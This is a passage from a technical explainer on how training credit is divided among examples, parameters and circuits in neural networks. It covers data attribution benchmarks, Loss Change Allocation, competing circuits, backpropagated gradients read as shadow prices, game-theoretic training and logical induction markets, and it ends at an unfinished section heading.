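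A high LDS means that the scores rank subsets well, but the scores could still have the wrong scale, because doubling them all leaves the ranks unchanged. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the LDS either, since every subset has the same number of examples. Scores that sum to zero can therefore get the same LDS as scores that sum to the whole fall in loss, so the total of the profits has to be checked separately.

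Randomness in training also lowers the LDS. Two models trained on the same subset will differ if their starting parameters or data order differ. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, measure this with the ratio λ of the variance due to randomness to the variance due to the choice of subset. If ρ is the correlation without noise, averaging *R* training runs per subset gives an ordinary (Pearson) correlation of

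$$\frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}}.$$

For an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, λ was 3.43, so even perfect scores would reach only 0.48 with one run per subset and 0.77 with five. For GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, λ was 0.39, so perfect scores could reach 0.85 with a single run. Vary and colleagues estimate λ from the differences between repeated runs and correct for it. With two runs per subset, they reproduced the usual five-run results using between a fifth and half as much retraining. Researchers can also share retraining results. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) describes a test that reuses published results from retraining GPT-2 on 100 subsets.

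Quirke and colleagues compared four methods on GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, using 400 retrained models and 50 evaluation examples.

| Method | How it estimates removal | LDS |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Differentiates through every training step | 0.983 |
| SOURCE | Divides training into a few segments and treats curvature as constant in each | 0.387 |
| EK-FAC | Applies an influence function to the finished model | 0.257 |
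| TrackStar | Applies an influence function to compressed gradients | 0.184 |

This supports MAGIC's original results with a separate implementation. Some of the gap may arise because MAGIC predicts one specific run, while the other methods are designed to predict average behaviour. Scores from different papers are also hard to compare. For example, Vary and colleagues obtained 0.464 for EK-FAC on the same kind of task, but they averaged its scores over ten models and used five training runs per subset.

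Quirke and colleagues also tested MAGIC on a model with 7 billion parameters, which they fine-tuned on 130 million tokens, mostly related to biosecurity. When they retrained it without the 10 per cent of tokens that MAGIC ranked highest, the loss on biosecurity questions rose by 0.062. Leaving out a random 10 per cent raised it by 0.003. This is good evidence that the highest-ranked tokens matter as a group, but it does not test their order within that group.

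### Where the estimates still fail

The AdamW formula that Deng and colleagues derived loses accuracy at high learning rates in language models too. On Llama 3.2-1B, its rank correlation with the true effects was 0.67 at the lowest learning rate and 0.28 at a rate 12 times as high. The formula treats each later update as linear, which adds an error that grows with the size of the step. On small digit classifiers, it ranked the examples within a batch almost perfectly near the end of training, when few steps remained.

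Adding up individual scores can also give the wrong value for a group when examples work together. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) gives an example with four groups of training data. The model succeeds if it has at least one of groups 1 and 2 and at least one of groups 3 and 4. By symmetry, each group has a Shapley value of 1/4, so the sum for any pair is 1/2. But groups 1 and 3 together are worth 1, while groups 1 and 2 together are worth 0. Removal values don't distinguish these pairs either, because removing any one group from the full set changes nothing.

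Researchers cannot retrain the largest language models hundreds of times, so they often test attribution by retrieval. They check whether a method gives its highest scores to the training texts that state a fact the model has learned. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes a benchmark of this kind with invented facts, so the model could have learned each one only from known documents. Its results show that redundant documents lower attribution performance. If ten documents state the same fact, deleting one may leave the model's answer unchanged, so a method that perfectly estimated the effect of removing each document could still do badly on a retrieval test.

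## Dividing the profit among parameters and subnetworks

We can also divide a training step's profit among the parameters instead of the training examples. In *LCA*, Lan, Liu and colleagues (2019) introduced a method for this called Loss Change Allocation. It credits each parameter with its movement multiplied by the slope of the loss with respect to that parameter.

The method rests on the fundamental theorem of calculus. If the parameters follow any path from $\theta_0$ to $\theta_T$, the fall in loss is

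$$L(\theta_0)-L(\theta_T) = -\int \nabla L(\theta)\cdot d\theta = \sum_j\left(-\int \frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta_j}\,d\theta_j\right).$$

The term for parameter *j* is its profit, and the profits add up to the total fall in loss. Lan and colleagues use the opposite sign, so parameters that help have negative values. Their *L* is the average loss on the whole training set, but the loss on a held-out example would work the same way.

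Suppose a model predicts *a* + *b*, both parameters start at 0, and the loss is ½(1 − *a* − *b*)². One step raises *a* to 0.6 and *b* to 0.2, and the loss falls from 0.5 to 0.02. Along the straight line between these points, the loss falls at a rate of 1 per unit increase in either parameter at the start, 0.6 halfway and 0.2 at the end. The average rate is 0.6, and multiplying it by each parameter's change gives a share of the profit of 0.36 for *a* and 0.12 for *b*. These shares equal the Shapley values of the two training examples that pushed a single parameter by 0.6 and 0.2. Moving *a* and *b* one after the other would divide the same total differently. Lan and colleagues follow the optimiser's path, joining successive parameter settings with straight lines.

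A computer can calculate the gradient at only a few points on each line. Lan and colleagues use Simpson's rule, which averages the gradients at the start, midpoint and end with weights of 1/6, 4/6 and 1/6, and they divide the step into shorter pieces if the error is still too large. For a small residual network, using only the gradient at the start of each step overstated the total fall in loss by about 1,190 per cent. With Simpson's rule, the error was about 0.03 per cent.

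To first order, and with plain gradient descent, the profits of examples and parameters fit into a single table, although neither Lan and colleagues nor Garima and colleagues draw one up. The entry for training example *i* and parameter *j* is

$$\eta\,\frac{\partial \ell_e}{\partial\theta_j}\,\frac{\partial \ell_i}{\partial\theta_j}.$$

Adding up a row gives the example's TracIn profit, and adding up a column gives the parameter's profit.

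### Parameters and layers that lose

Lan and colleagues tested four image classifiers with between 84,000 and 1.4 million parameters, two trained on handwritten digits and two on CIFAR-10. Depending on the network and optimiser, an average of 50 to 58 per cent of the parameters with any effect made a profit in a given step. The figure was 50.7 per cent for the residual network trained with stochastic gradient descent. Most parameters made a profit in about half of the steps and a loss in the others, so no stable group produced most of the profit.

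If training used the whole dataset and took small enough steps, every parameter would profit or break even. A parameter with slope *g* would move by −η*g* and earn η*g*², which is never negative. Noise in the batches accounts for some of the losses. When Lan and colleagues used batches of 5,000 images, a tenth of the training data, the share of profitable parameters in the residual network rose to 56 per cent. Momentum also contributes, because it often carries a parameter across a valley in the training loss, and the parameter profits on the way down but loses on the way up the other side. In the residual network, the average weight reversed direction about every seven steps.

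In ten runs of training, these swings left the residual network's first and last layers with a net loss instead of cancelling out over each layer. Freezing the first layer at its random starting values stopped its losses, but the other layers' profits were then smaller and the network did no better. Freezing the last layer improved both training and test loss.

Lan and colleagues suggest that the last layer lags behind the others. As the other layers move, they change the shape of the valley it is crossing, so if it reacts late, it can climb a steep slope that flattens before it comes back down. With a momentum of 0.9, each update relies on gradients that are nine steps old on average. Lan and colleagues reduced this delay from nine steps to zero for the last layer alone, and its profit rose almost in a straight line. The neighbouring layers earned less and eventually made losses.

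This is good evidence that timing matters. Lowering momentum in its usual form also makes a layer's steps smaller overall, but smaller steps alone had a different effect. When Lan and colleagues cut the last layer's learning rate to a tenth, the layers' profits were similar to those with the last layer frozen, whereas removing the delay made the last layer highly profitable.

Freezing a layer that makes a loss does not always improve training. The last layer of AllCNN, another CIFAR-10 network, also made a loss, but freezing it raised the network's final loss. In both digit classifiers, every layer made a profit.

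### Accounts for larger models

Computing these profits requires a gradient over the whole training set at every step, which took 18 to 20 seconds per step for the residual network on one GPU. In *Understanding Learning Dynamics for Neural Machine Translation*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2020) used a random batch instead, which only doubled the training time for a translation model. In a trial on 10,000 sentences, the sampled and exact calculations ranked the model's parts in nearly the same order. The last layers of the encoder, which reads the source text, and of the decoder, which writes the translation, contributed most, while the word embeddings, the vectors that represent words, contributed little.

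The results are a rough guide at best. They use the first-order formula that was very inaccurate in Lan and colleagues' tests, and they average over the parameters in each group, so a very large group can look unimportant even if its total profit is high. The paper also doesn't report how many parameters made a profit, so it doesn't show whether the nearly even split holds in larger models. *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws* (2025) covers language models with up to 472 million parameters, but it factors each step's first-order gain into the length of the update, the length of the gradient and the cosine of the angle between them, rather than dividing the gain among parameters.

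### What a part is worth in the finished model

The frozen last layer received no profit because its parameters never changed, even though every prediction passed through it. Researchers measure how much a finished model depends on a part by ablation, which means disabling the part and seeing how much worse the model performs.

Removing parts one at a time can miss the importance of parts that do the same job, just as it can with duplicate training examples. In *Neuron Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou (2020) therefore estimate a part's Shapley value by averaging its effect over many random orders of removal. They worked with filters, the units of an image network that each respond to one pattern anywhere in the picture. They removed a filter by fixing its output at its average value, without retraining the network.

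Inception-v3, a standard image classifier, has 17,216 filters. Removing the ten filters scored as most valuable cut its accuracy from 74 to 38 per cent, and removing the top 20 cut it to 8 per cent. Removing 20 random filters made no difference. A trained network can therefore depend heavily on a tiny fraction of its parts, even if about half of all parameters make a profit at each step of training.

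A filter's value also depends on which result the researcher measures. Ghorbani and Zou used accuracy on a test set balanced by race and gender to score the filters of a network that classified faces by gender. When they disabled the filters with the most negative values, accuracy on the faces of black women rose from 54.7 to 81.9 per cent, while accuracy on the original test data fell only slightly.

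Ablation removes a part of the trained model and leaves the rest unchanged. If the part had been missing from the start of training, other parts might have learned to perform its function. So a part can have a low profit and a high ablation value, and training without it might still have produced an equally good model.

### Where to draw the boundaries

The Shapley value of a subnetwork depends on how we divide up the rest of the network. Suppose a model works only if part A is present along with at least one of two interchangeable parts, B1 and B2. If all three are separate players, A receives 2/3 of the credit, and B1 and B2 receive 1/6 each. If we count B1 and B2 as one subnetwork, it and A receive 1/2 each. This grouping raises the total share of B1 and B2 from 1/3 to 1/2 without changing the model.

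Loss Change Allocation avoids this problem, because a layer's profit is always the sum of its parameters' profits. But how it divides the profit depends on the choice of axes. For example, if the loss has a slope of −3 in one parameter and 1 in another, and a small step raises both by 0.1, the first earns 0.3 and the second loses 0.1. If we instead use the parameters' sum and difference as axes, the same step changes only the sum, so that direction earns the whole 0.2 and neither direction loses. The finding that nearly half of parameters lose in each step therefore partly results from counting individual weights.

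The choice of axes affects the results. Kangaslahti and colleagues extended Loss Change Allocation to arbitrary directions and chose those in which the training loss curved most sharply. In their addition task, the highest share of digits involving a carry in any group was 97 per cent with these directions, compared with 79 per cent when the axes were individual weights. They tested only small models and regard the best choice of directions as an open question.

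### Evidence that subnetworks compete

Researchers often call a subnetwork that carries out a recognisable computation a circuit. Some of the clearest evidence that circuits compete comes from grokking, in which a network fits its training data but fails on new data, then suddenly generalises after much more training.

Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, trained a network with 1,000 hidden neurons to multiply three entries in a list of 40, each +1 or −1, without specifying which three. The network's predictions depended on many neurons before it generalised, but afterwards six or eight neurons could reproduce them. The weights of those neurons had begun to grow rapidly shortly before the change, while the weights of the others slowly shrank. The timing suggests that one subnetwork displaced another, but Merrill and colleagues did not interfere with the growth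 to test whether it caused the change.

Weight decay may explain why the generalising circuit replaces the memorising one. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits from small parameters. The memorising circuit needs larger parameters as the training set grows, but the generalising circuit does not, so above some critical dataset size the generalising circuit is more efficient. Weight decay favours the more efficient circuit because it shrinks all parameters.

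The theory correctly predicted that grokking could be reversed. Varma and colleagues took networks that had learned to generalise and continued training them on fewer examples. When the number of examples was below a certain threshold, test accuracy dropped sharply to nearly zero, and the threshold did not depend on the strength of weight decay. But grokking can happen without weight decay, so the theory is incomplete.

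Circuits can also compete by removing each other's reason to learn. Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, studied a small transformer that could predict a token in two ways. It could memorise which tokens usually go together, or it could use an induction head, a circuit that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came next. The second method is a form of in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from its input without changing its weights. Let $f_r$ be the share of queries with rare tokens, which the model cannot memorise, and $f_v$ the share of the remaining queries in which a common token has an unusual partner. Musat and colleagues prove that a fully formed memorising circuit multiplies the induction head's average gradient by about

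$$f_r + (1-f_r)f_v.$$

If both shares are 10 per cent, the gradient falls to 19 per cent of its former size. The memorising circuit has already brought the loss on the other queries close to zero, so the induction head can barely reduce it further. The proof requires simplified embeddings and a large vocabulary.

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) tests this kind of race more directly. Gibson and colleagues trained transformers on sequences from a fixed set of random processes. A network could either memorise the processes or learn a general method for estimating any process from the sequence it was given. With fewer than about 94 processes, the networks went straight to memorising. With more, they learned the general method, though some memorised later. When the researchers slowed only the general circuit's learning, this threshold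 roughly doubled. When they sped up memorisation by telling the network which process it was seeing, the threshold rose about tenfold. This is strong evidence that the outcome depends on which circuit learns faster, not only on which would eventually predict better.

Rival circuits can also help each other. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer to label handwritten characters after seeing two labelled examples. The model first learned to copy the label from the matching example. It later switched to recalling the label from its weights, but still needed that label to appear in the input. During the switch, the second layer hardly changed, while the first took on a different role.

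A new network made little progress on data that only the copying strategy could solve. It learned quickly once Singh and colleagues gave it the second layer from a network that had finished training with the recall strategy. But the copying strategy did not emerge if the recall strategy had already fully formed. The second layer is therefore part of both circuits, so its profit cannot be assigned to just "copying" or just "recall".

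### Whether parts have wealth

In a Kelly market, wealth determines how far a trader can move the price. Gibson and colleagues use a simple model of competing circuits with a similar feature. The network's probability for the correct answer is

$$\pi = \vartheta\pi_a + (1-\vartheta)\pi_b,$$

where $\pi_a$ and $\pi_b$ are the two circuits' predictions and ϑ is a gate that determines the weight on each. This is also the price set by two Kelly traders who hold shares ϑ and 1 − ϑ of the money, though Gibson and colleagues do not make the comparison. Gradient descent on the logarithmic loss moves ϑ in proportion to $(\pi_a-\pi_b)/\pi$. Kelly settlement changes it by the same quantity multiplied by ϑ(1 − ϑ).

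The gate also affects how quickly the circuits learn, because the gradient that reaches each circuit is proportional to its weight. A circuit with a small early lead can gain weight, learn faster and leave its rival with almost no gradient, even if the rival would have become more accurate. Kelly traders, by contrast, keep their beliefs when they have little money, so they can recover if their forecasts turn out to be better.

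A part can also have something like wealth without a gate. Suppose its strength is *w* = *u*², where *u* is the parameter that training adjusts, and let *g* be the slope of the loss with respect to *w*. Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent in infinitely small steps, the chain rule gives *du*/*dt* = −2*ug*, and therefore

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = 2u\,\frac{du}{dt} = -4wg.$$

If two parts face the same slope, one with a strength of 1 grows 100 times as fast as one with a strength of 0.01. With a constant slope, *w* is proportional to $e^{-4gt}$, the same exponential form as the weights in Weighted Majority. If $p_i$ is part *i*'s share of the total strength, it changes at the rate

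$$\frac{dp_i}{dt} = -4p_i\Big(g_i-\sum_j p_j g_j\Big).$$

A part therefore gains share only if its slope is more favourable than the average, weighted by strength.

Real networks usually contain products of different parameters instead of squares. For example, the effect of a ReLU neuron depends on its incoming weights multiplied by its outgoing weight. If *w* = *uv*, gradient flow keeps *u*² − *v*² at a constant value *c*, and

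$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\sqrt{4w^2+c^2}\;g.$$

When *w* is small compared with *c*, it grows at a steady rate regardless of its strength. Once *w* is much larger than *c*, its growth is nearly proportional to its strength. Varma and colleagues built a simple model of grokking from such products. One factor of each circuit starts at zero, and the other starts much smaller in the generalising circuit than in the memorising one. If the nonzero factors were 0.1 and 1, the memorising circuit would start growing 100 times as fast under the same slope.

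Proportional growth fails in other cases too. If *w* is the product of three equal factors, its growth rate is proportional to $w^{4/3}$, which gives strong parts an even greater advantage. Adam reduces their advantage. If we idealise Adam as moving *u* at a fixed speed, *w* = *u*² grows at a rate proportional to √*w*, so the part with strength 1 grows only ten times as fast as the part with strength 0.01.

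Large steps can reverse the direction in which *w* changes. One step of gradient descent on *u* multiplies *w* = *u*² by (1 − 2η*g*)². With a learning rate η of 0.1 and a slope *g* of 1, this factor is 0.64, close to the 0.67 predicted by exponential decay. With a slope of 15, *u* overshoots zero and *w* quadruples, even though increasing *w* increases the loss.

Even when a part's growth is proportional to its strength, its strength does not measure its accumulated profit the way a Kelly trader's wealth does. Under gradient flow, a part with *w* = *u*² earns profit at the rate 4*wg*², which is positive whether the part grows or shrinks. For example, if a memorising circuit harms predictions, training weakens it, and Loss Change Allocation credits its parameters with the resulting fall in loss.

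## Reading backpropagated gradients as prices

Training also resembles a supply chain in which each layer of a network is a firm and the activations it passes on are its goods. Backpropagation computes each good's marginal value, or shadow price, which is the gradient of the objective with respect to that activation. The objective is minus the loss, so a positive shadow price means that slightly increasing the activation would lower the loss. Unlike prices in a betting market, shadow prices are not probabilities and can be negative.

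### A supply chain and the chain rule

Suppose one company turns natural gas into ethylene, a second turns ethylene into polyethylene, and a third makes plastic boxes from polyethylene. From *b* units of polyethylene, the third company makes *c*(*b*) boxes. Its operating profit, meaning revenue minus the cost of inputs, is

$$P_c\,c(b) - P_b\,b,$$

where $P_c$ is the price of a box and $P_b$ the price of polyethylene. If the company is too small to affect either price, it buys polyethylene until one more unit would add nothing to its profit, which happens when $P_b = P_c\,c'(b)$. The same reasoning for the second company, which makes *b*(*a*) units of polyethylene from *a* units of ethylene, gives $P_a = P_b\,b'(a)$. If a box costs 1, then

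$$P_a = c'(b)\,b'(a),$$

the derivative of the number of boxes with respect to the amount of ethylene. Prices travel up the supply chain by the chain rule, just as gradients travel back through a network.

*Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2025) credits John Wentworth with this 2018 argument and extends it to firms that trade many goods. If a firm can predict the prices *p* of its outputs, it can offer $J^{\top}p$ for its inputs, where *J* is the matrix of derivatives of its outputs with respect to its inputs. The extension assumes stable prices and a fixed network of buyers and sellers.

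An activation that feeds two neurons reaches both in full, whereas two companies can't use the same unit of polyethylene. So if one more unit of an activation is worth 3 to one neuron and 5 to the other, its shadow price is 8, but a unit of polyethylene with the same two uses would be worth only 5. The comparison between activations and goods is cleanest for a single chain of layers, where each layer sells all its activations to the next as one bundle.

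### Layers that increase their own profit

In such a chain, layer *k* turns the activations $x_{k-1}$ into $x_k = F_k(x_{k-1};\theta_k)$, and a consumer at the end values the final output at *U*, which is minus the loss. The shadow prices start with $\lambda_n = \nabla U(x_n)$ for the last layer and continue backwards with

$$\lambda_{k-1} = J_k^{\top}\lambda_k.$$

Apart from their sign, these are the gradients that backpropagation computes. Now post the shadow prices and hold them fixed. Layer *k*'s operating profit is

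$$\lambda_k\cdot F_k(x_{k-1};\theta_k) - \lambda_{k-1}\cdot x_{k-1}.$$

Only the revenue depends on the layer's own parameters, and by the chain rule its gradient with respect to $\theta_k$ equals that of *U*. So if every layer takes a small step that increases its own operating profit, the layers together perform one step of gradient descent on the loss.

The layers must be differentiable, and the prices must stay fixed while the layers calculate their steps. The loss does not have to be convex, and the market does not have to be in equilibrium. Activations must also be non-negative if we treat them as quantities of goods. ReLU units ensure this by replacing negative numbers with zero. A bias, the constant that a unit adds to its weighted inputs, then acts as a supply from outside the chain.

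Suppose the input is 1 and two layers multiply it by 2 and then by 3, so the hidden activation is 2 and the output is 6. If the target is 10 and the loss is half the squared error, the loss is 8. The output's shadow price is 4 and the hidden activation's is 12. At these prices, the first layer's operating profit rises by 12 per unit of its weight, and the second layer's rises by 8. After a gradient step with a learning rate of 0.01, the weights become 2.12 and 3.08. The predicted gains at the posted prices are 1.44 and 0.64, which are also the first-order version of the profits in Loss Change Allocation. They total 2.08, close to the actual fall in loss of 1.98.

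With a learning rate of 0.2, the posted prices predict a gain of 41.6, more than five times the whole loss, but the loss actually rises to 52. The layers also can't maximise their profits as the plastics companies do, because at a fixed price of 12 the first layer's profit would keep growing with its weight. The shadow prices give each layer a direction for its step but don't determine the step's size.

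### Markets that train by trading

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh also describe a market that does not train by gradients. Traders bid for the right to act on the current state and cannot bid more than their wealth. The highest bidder pays the previous owner, transforms the state, collects any reward and then sells the new state to the next winner. The paper proves that for any fully connected ReLU network, some market of this kind performs the same forward pass. In the construction, the state holds the activations, each trader applies one fixed set of weights and biases, and only the traders whose parameters match the network's have any money.

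The construction takes the right parameters as given, so it does not show that trading would find them. Training moves wealth between traders without changing their parameters, so it can only select from parameters already in the market, whereas a gradient shows how to improve the current ones. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh acknowledge that searching through traders is inefficient by comparison and that the market would have to store many more traders than the network needs. They suggest, among other things, letting each trader learn its own parameters by backpropagation. They report no experiments.

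The price in this auction also reflects the value of the whole state, whereas a shadow price is the value of slightly more of one activation. If the last step earns a reward of 6, a trader who pays 5 for the right to take it makes 1. A rival could still profit by offering 5.50, so competition pushes the price towards 6, the state's full value.

The idea goes back to John Holland's 1985 bucket brigade, in which simple rules bid for the right to post messages on a shared board. Eric Baum's 1999 Hayek machine added strict property rights and sold the right to act to the highest bidder.

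### Units as players in a game

Game theory gives more precise results about networks whose parts each pursue a payoff. The simplest game in *Deep Learning Games* (Schuurmans and Zinkevich, 2016) has two players. One chooses the weights of a linear model. For each training example, the other chooses a linear function that never exceeds the loss, and receives that function's value at the model's prediction. The second player's best choice is the tangent to the loss at that prediction.

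If the loss is convex in the prediction, the game's Nash equilibria correspond to the global minima of the training loss. At a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. Under a standard regularity condition, the correspondence also holds when the weights must stay within a convex set.

For deeper networks, Schuurmans and Zinkevich add two players for each unit, one who chooses its incoming weights and another who chooses tangents to its activation function. Backpropagation computes the slopes of these tangents. When the tangents are fixed, the weight-choosing player's payoff is linear in the unit's incoming weights. The posted shadow prices had the same effect on the layers in the chain.

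Their theorem for deep networks requires a network without cycles, differentiable convex activation functions, a loss that is convex in the output, and constraints that apply to each unit's weights separately. The Nash equilibria then correspond to the points that satisfy the first-order conditions for a minimum. Without constraints, these are the points where the gradient is zero.

An equilibrium may be far from the best point. For example, a model's output might be the product of two weights, with a target of 1. If both weights are zero, changing either one alone leaves the output at zero, so this is an equilibrium. Changing both weights to 1 would bring the loss to zero.

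Schuurmans and Zinkevich used the game to train networks with regret matching, an algorithm that favours options that would have done better than its past choices. Each of a unit's options puts all the permitted weight on one incoming connection, with a positive or negative sign. They tested the method on handwritten digits with a fully connected network and a convolutional network. It reduced the training loss about as fast as RMSProp, a common optimiser with adaptive step sizes, and outperformed stochastic gradient descent and Adam, although they had tuned the step sizes of all three optimisers. Its test error was also lower. In the fully connected network, it set 32, 26 and 63 per cent of the weights in successive layers to zero.

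That is good evidence that units playing separate games can train a small network. The test errors are harder to compare, because regret matching limited the total size of each unit's weights and the standard optimisers did not. The limit also encourages zero weights. Regret matching needs no learning rate, but it worked well in deep networks only after Schuurmans and Zinkevich gave it large random starting regrets. An exponential-weights method with the same form as Weighted Majority was not competitive in the deep networks, even after tuning.

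The theorem excludes ReLU units because their activation function has a kink. *Deep Online Convex Optimization with Gated Games* (Balduzzi, 2016) covers them by treating each unit as a gate that is open or closed for a given input. With the gates fixed, the network's output is linear in any one unit's weights, so a loss that is convex in the output is also convex in those weights. Balduzzi proves that ReLU networks converge to a critical point, where the gradient is zero, at a rate that depends on each unit's regret over the rounds in which it is active. The proof holds even for adversarial data, but the critical point may not be a local minimum.

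*Grammars for Games* notes that the players in a game of this kind can be units, layers or entire networks. A successful game-theoretic proof is therefore not evidence that any one of these divisions is the network's natural set of agents.

### Smooth markets

The units in an ordinary network share one objective, but other systems train networks with conflicting objectives. In a generative adversarial network, for example, one network produces fake images and another tries to detect them. Balduzzi, Czarnecki and colleagues (2020), in *Smooth Markets*, study a class of games that includes many such systems. Player *i*, with parameters $w_i$, receives the payoff

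$$\pi_i = f_i(w_i) + \sum_{j\ne i} g_{ij}(w_i,w_j), \qquad g_{ij} = -g_{ji}.$$

Whatever one player gains from an interaction, the other loses.

The cancellation prevents some runaway behaviour. Suppose instead that two players have payoffs of $w_1w_2 - 0.05w_1^2$ and $w_1w_2 - 0.05w_2^2$. Each player has a finite best choice if the other's parameter is fixed, but if both parameters start at 1 and both players follow their gradients, the parameters grow without limit.

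Balduzzi and colleagues prove that a resting point in a smooth market is a local Nash equilibrium exactly when it is stable. Players who start close enough to a stable point converge to it, whatever their learning rates. The players' parameters also stay bounded if every player's expected gains diminish once its parameters are large enough. These results assume twice-differentiable payoffs and continuous time, so they may not hold for training in discrete steps.

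Even in a smooth market, the players' expected gains cannot be added to get their combined gain. Suppose the payoffs are $w_1w_2$ and $-w_1w_2$, with $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 2$. With a learning rate of 1, the first player would gain 4 by taking a gradient step alone, and the second would gain 1. But the payoffs always sum to zero, so their combined gain must be zero, not 5. Balduzzi and colleagues instead track how fast each player's forecast of its own gain changes, because these rates can be added across players.

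In a supply chain of layers, each payment is one layer's revenue and another's cost, as in a smooth market. But a payment between two layers may also depend on a third layer's weight, which the definition of a smooth market does not allow. For example, if three layers multiply the input by $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$, and one unit of output is worth 1, the third layer pays the second $w_1w_2w_3$ times the input, which depends on the first layer's weight. Balduzzi and colleagues do not discuss this case, and their theorems do not cover it.

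### Why every layer breaks even

A more basic problem is that the supply-chain accounts can fail to show how much each layer contributes. In the earlier example, the layers multiply an input of 1 by 2 and then by 3, and a unit of output is worth 1. The second layer sells its output for 6, but it also pays 6 for two units of the hidden activation, which has a shadow price of 3. The first layer receives that 6 and pays 6 for its one unit of input, which has a shadow price of 6. Both layers therefore have an operating profit of zero.

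The same is true of any layered ReLU network without biases. If we multiply one layer's activations $x_k$ by a positive number *c*, every later activation and the output *y* are also *c* times as large. Differentiating $y(cx_k) = c\,y(x_k)$ with respect to *c*, and then setting *c* to 1, gives

$$\sum_i \frac{\partial y}{\partial x_{k,i}}\,x_{k,i} = y.$$

The left-hand side is the total value of the layer's activations at their shadow prices. This total is *y* at every layer, so revenue equals cost. Using minus the loss as the objective multiplies every shadow price by the same factor, so operating profits are still zero. The derivation assumes that no ReLU is exactly at its kink.

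The same zero-profit conclusion follows from a formula in Balduzzi's paper, though the paper does not state it. For a given input, the output is a unit's activation times the total weight of the paths from that unit to the output, plus the contribution of the paths that bypass the unit. Every path through a layered network crosses each layer once, so adding up the first term over all the units in a layer gives the whole output.

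A competitive firm makes no profit if doubling its inputs exactly doubles its output, but it can make one if it has diminishing returns. For example, if *b* units of polyethylene make 2√*b* boxes, then four units make four boxes. At that point, the marginal value of a unit is half a box, so four units priced at their marginal value cost two boxes, leaving a profit of two boxes.

Zero profit also shows that the link with gradient descent depends on holding prices fixed. After each step, backpropagation recalculates the prices, and every layer breaks even again, whatever its weights. If a layer's update accounted for this repricing, the gradient of its operating profit would be zero, and the layer would never learn.

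Biases change the result. If the first layer adds a bias of 1, the hidden activation becomes 3 and the output becomes 9. The layer's revenue rises to 9 while its cost stays at 6, so its operating profit is 3, which equals the bias (1) times its shadow price (3).

Normalisation, which divides activations by a measure of their overall size, can distort the accounts further. Doubling the activations that enter a pure normalisation step does not change its output, so their total value is zero. If no path bypasses the step, all the operating profit goes to that step and the earlier layers' goods are worth nothing in total, even though the network may be useless without them.

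Operating profit is therefore a poor measure of a layer's worth. In the example without biases, both layers break even, but setting either weight to zero would reduce the output from 6 to 0. Revenue is no better, because the two layers' revenues add up to 12, twice the output.

Shadow prices can still guide small changes to weights and activations, as they do in gradient descent, but they can give very inaccurate estimates of the effect of removing a part. Suppose a ReLU unit receives activations of 5 and 4 and subtracts the second from the first, so its output is 1. The first activation has a shadow price of 1, so its total value at that price is 5. Removing it would lower the output by only 1, because a ReLU's output cannot go below zero.

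The shadow price can also understate a contribution. Suppose a classifier with two classes gives the correct one a probability of 0.999, and one part of the network supplies the entire difference of 6.9 between the logits. The shadow price of that difference is 0.001, and multiplying it by 6.9 values the part's contribution at 0.007. Removing the part would return the probability to 0.5 and raise the loss by 0.69, a hundred times as much. Water is cheap for a similar reason, since one more litre is worth little where water is plentiful, even though nobody could live without any. Averaging the shadow price as the difference grows from 0 to 6.9, much as Loss Change Allocation averages slopes along a step, gives about 0.1, and multiplying this average by 6.9 recovers the full 0.69.

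## Testing whether a trained model can be exploited

A ledger of profits describes how training changed a model. We can also test whether someone could profit by betting against the finished model. If we treat its predictions as prices and a simple strategy keeps winning money, the predictions contain a mistake that the strategy exploits.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) presents the most demanding version of this idea. It aims to define good reasoning about claims that calculation alone can settle, such as whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Under ordinary probability theory, a perfectly consistent reasoner would already be certain about such a claim. If the claim is true, it follows from 1 + 1 = 2, which is certain, and a claim must be at least as probable as any statement that implies it.

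The traditional argument for consistency is that an inconsistent reasoner will accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. But *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) notes that anyone who knows a logical fact the reasoner doesn't can construct a Dutch book against it. No reasoner with limited computing power could avoid every Dutch book, so the paper asks only for protection against strategies that a computer can carry out efficiently.

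### Prices on mathematical claims

In this market, every sentence of a formal language has a share that pays 1 if the sentence is true. Prices change once a day. Traders may buy or sell any number of shares at the day's price, with no extra charge if their trades move the price. Meanwhile, a theorem prover publishes a growing list of proved sentences.

A trader is a program that produces its orders for day *n* within a time limited by some fixed power of *n*. Its orders may depend on the prices, but only continuously, so a tiny change in price cannot turn a large purchase into a large sale. This restriction deals with sentences such as "the price of this sentence is below 0.5", which is true, and so profitable to buy, at any price below 0.5, and false, and so profitable to sell, at any other price. A trader that could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 0.5 would profit at every price,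 but one with continuous orders must pass through a price at which it neither buys nor sells.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 0.5 forever and a trader buys one share a day. The trader's possible losses grow until the theorem prover reaches that sentence. After that, every share is certain to pay 1, so the trader's gains grow without limit. Garrabrant and colleagues define exploitation by valuing a trader's holdings under every assignment of "true" and "false" consistent with the sentences proved so far. A trader exploits the market if these values never fall below some fixed limit but have no upper limit. A logical inductor is a market that no efficient trader exploits.

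### Building prices that no efficient trader can exploit

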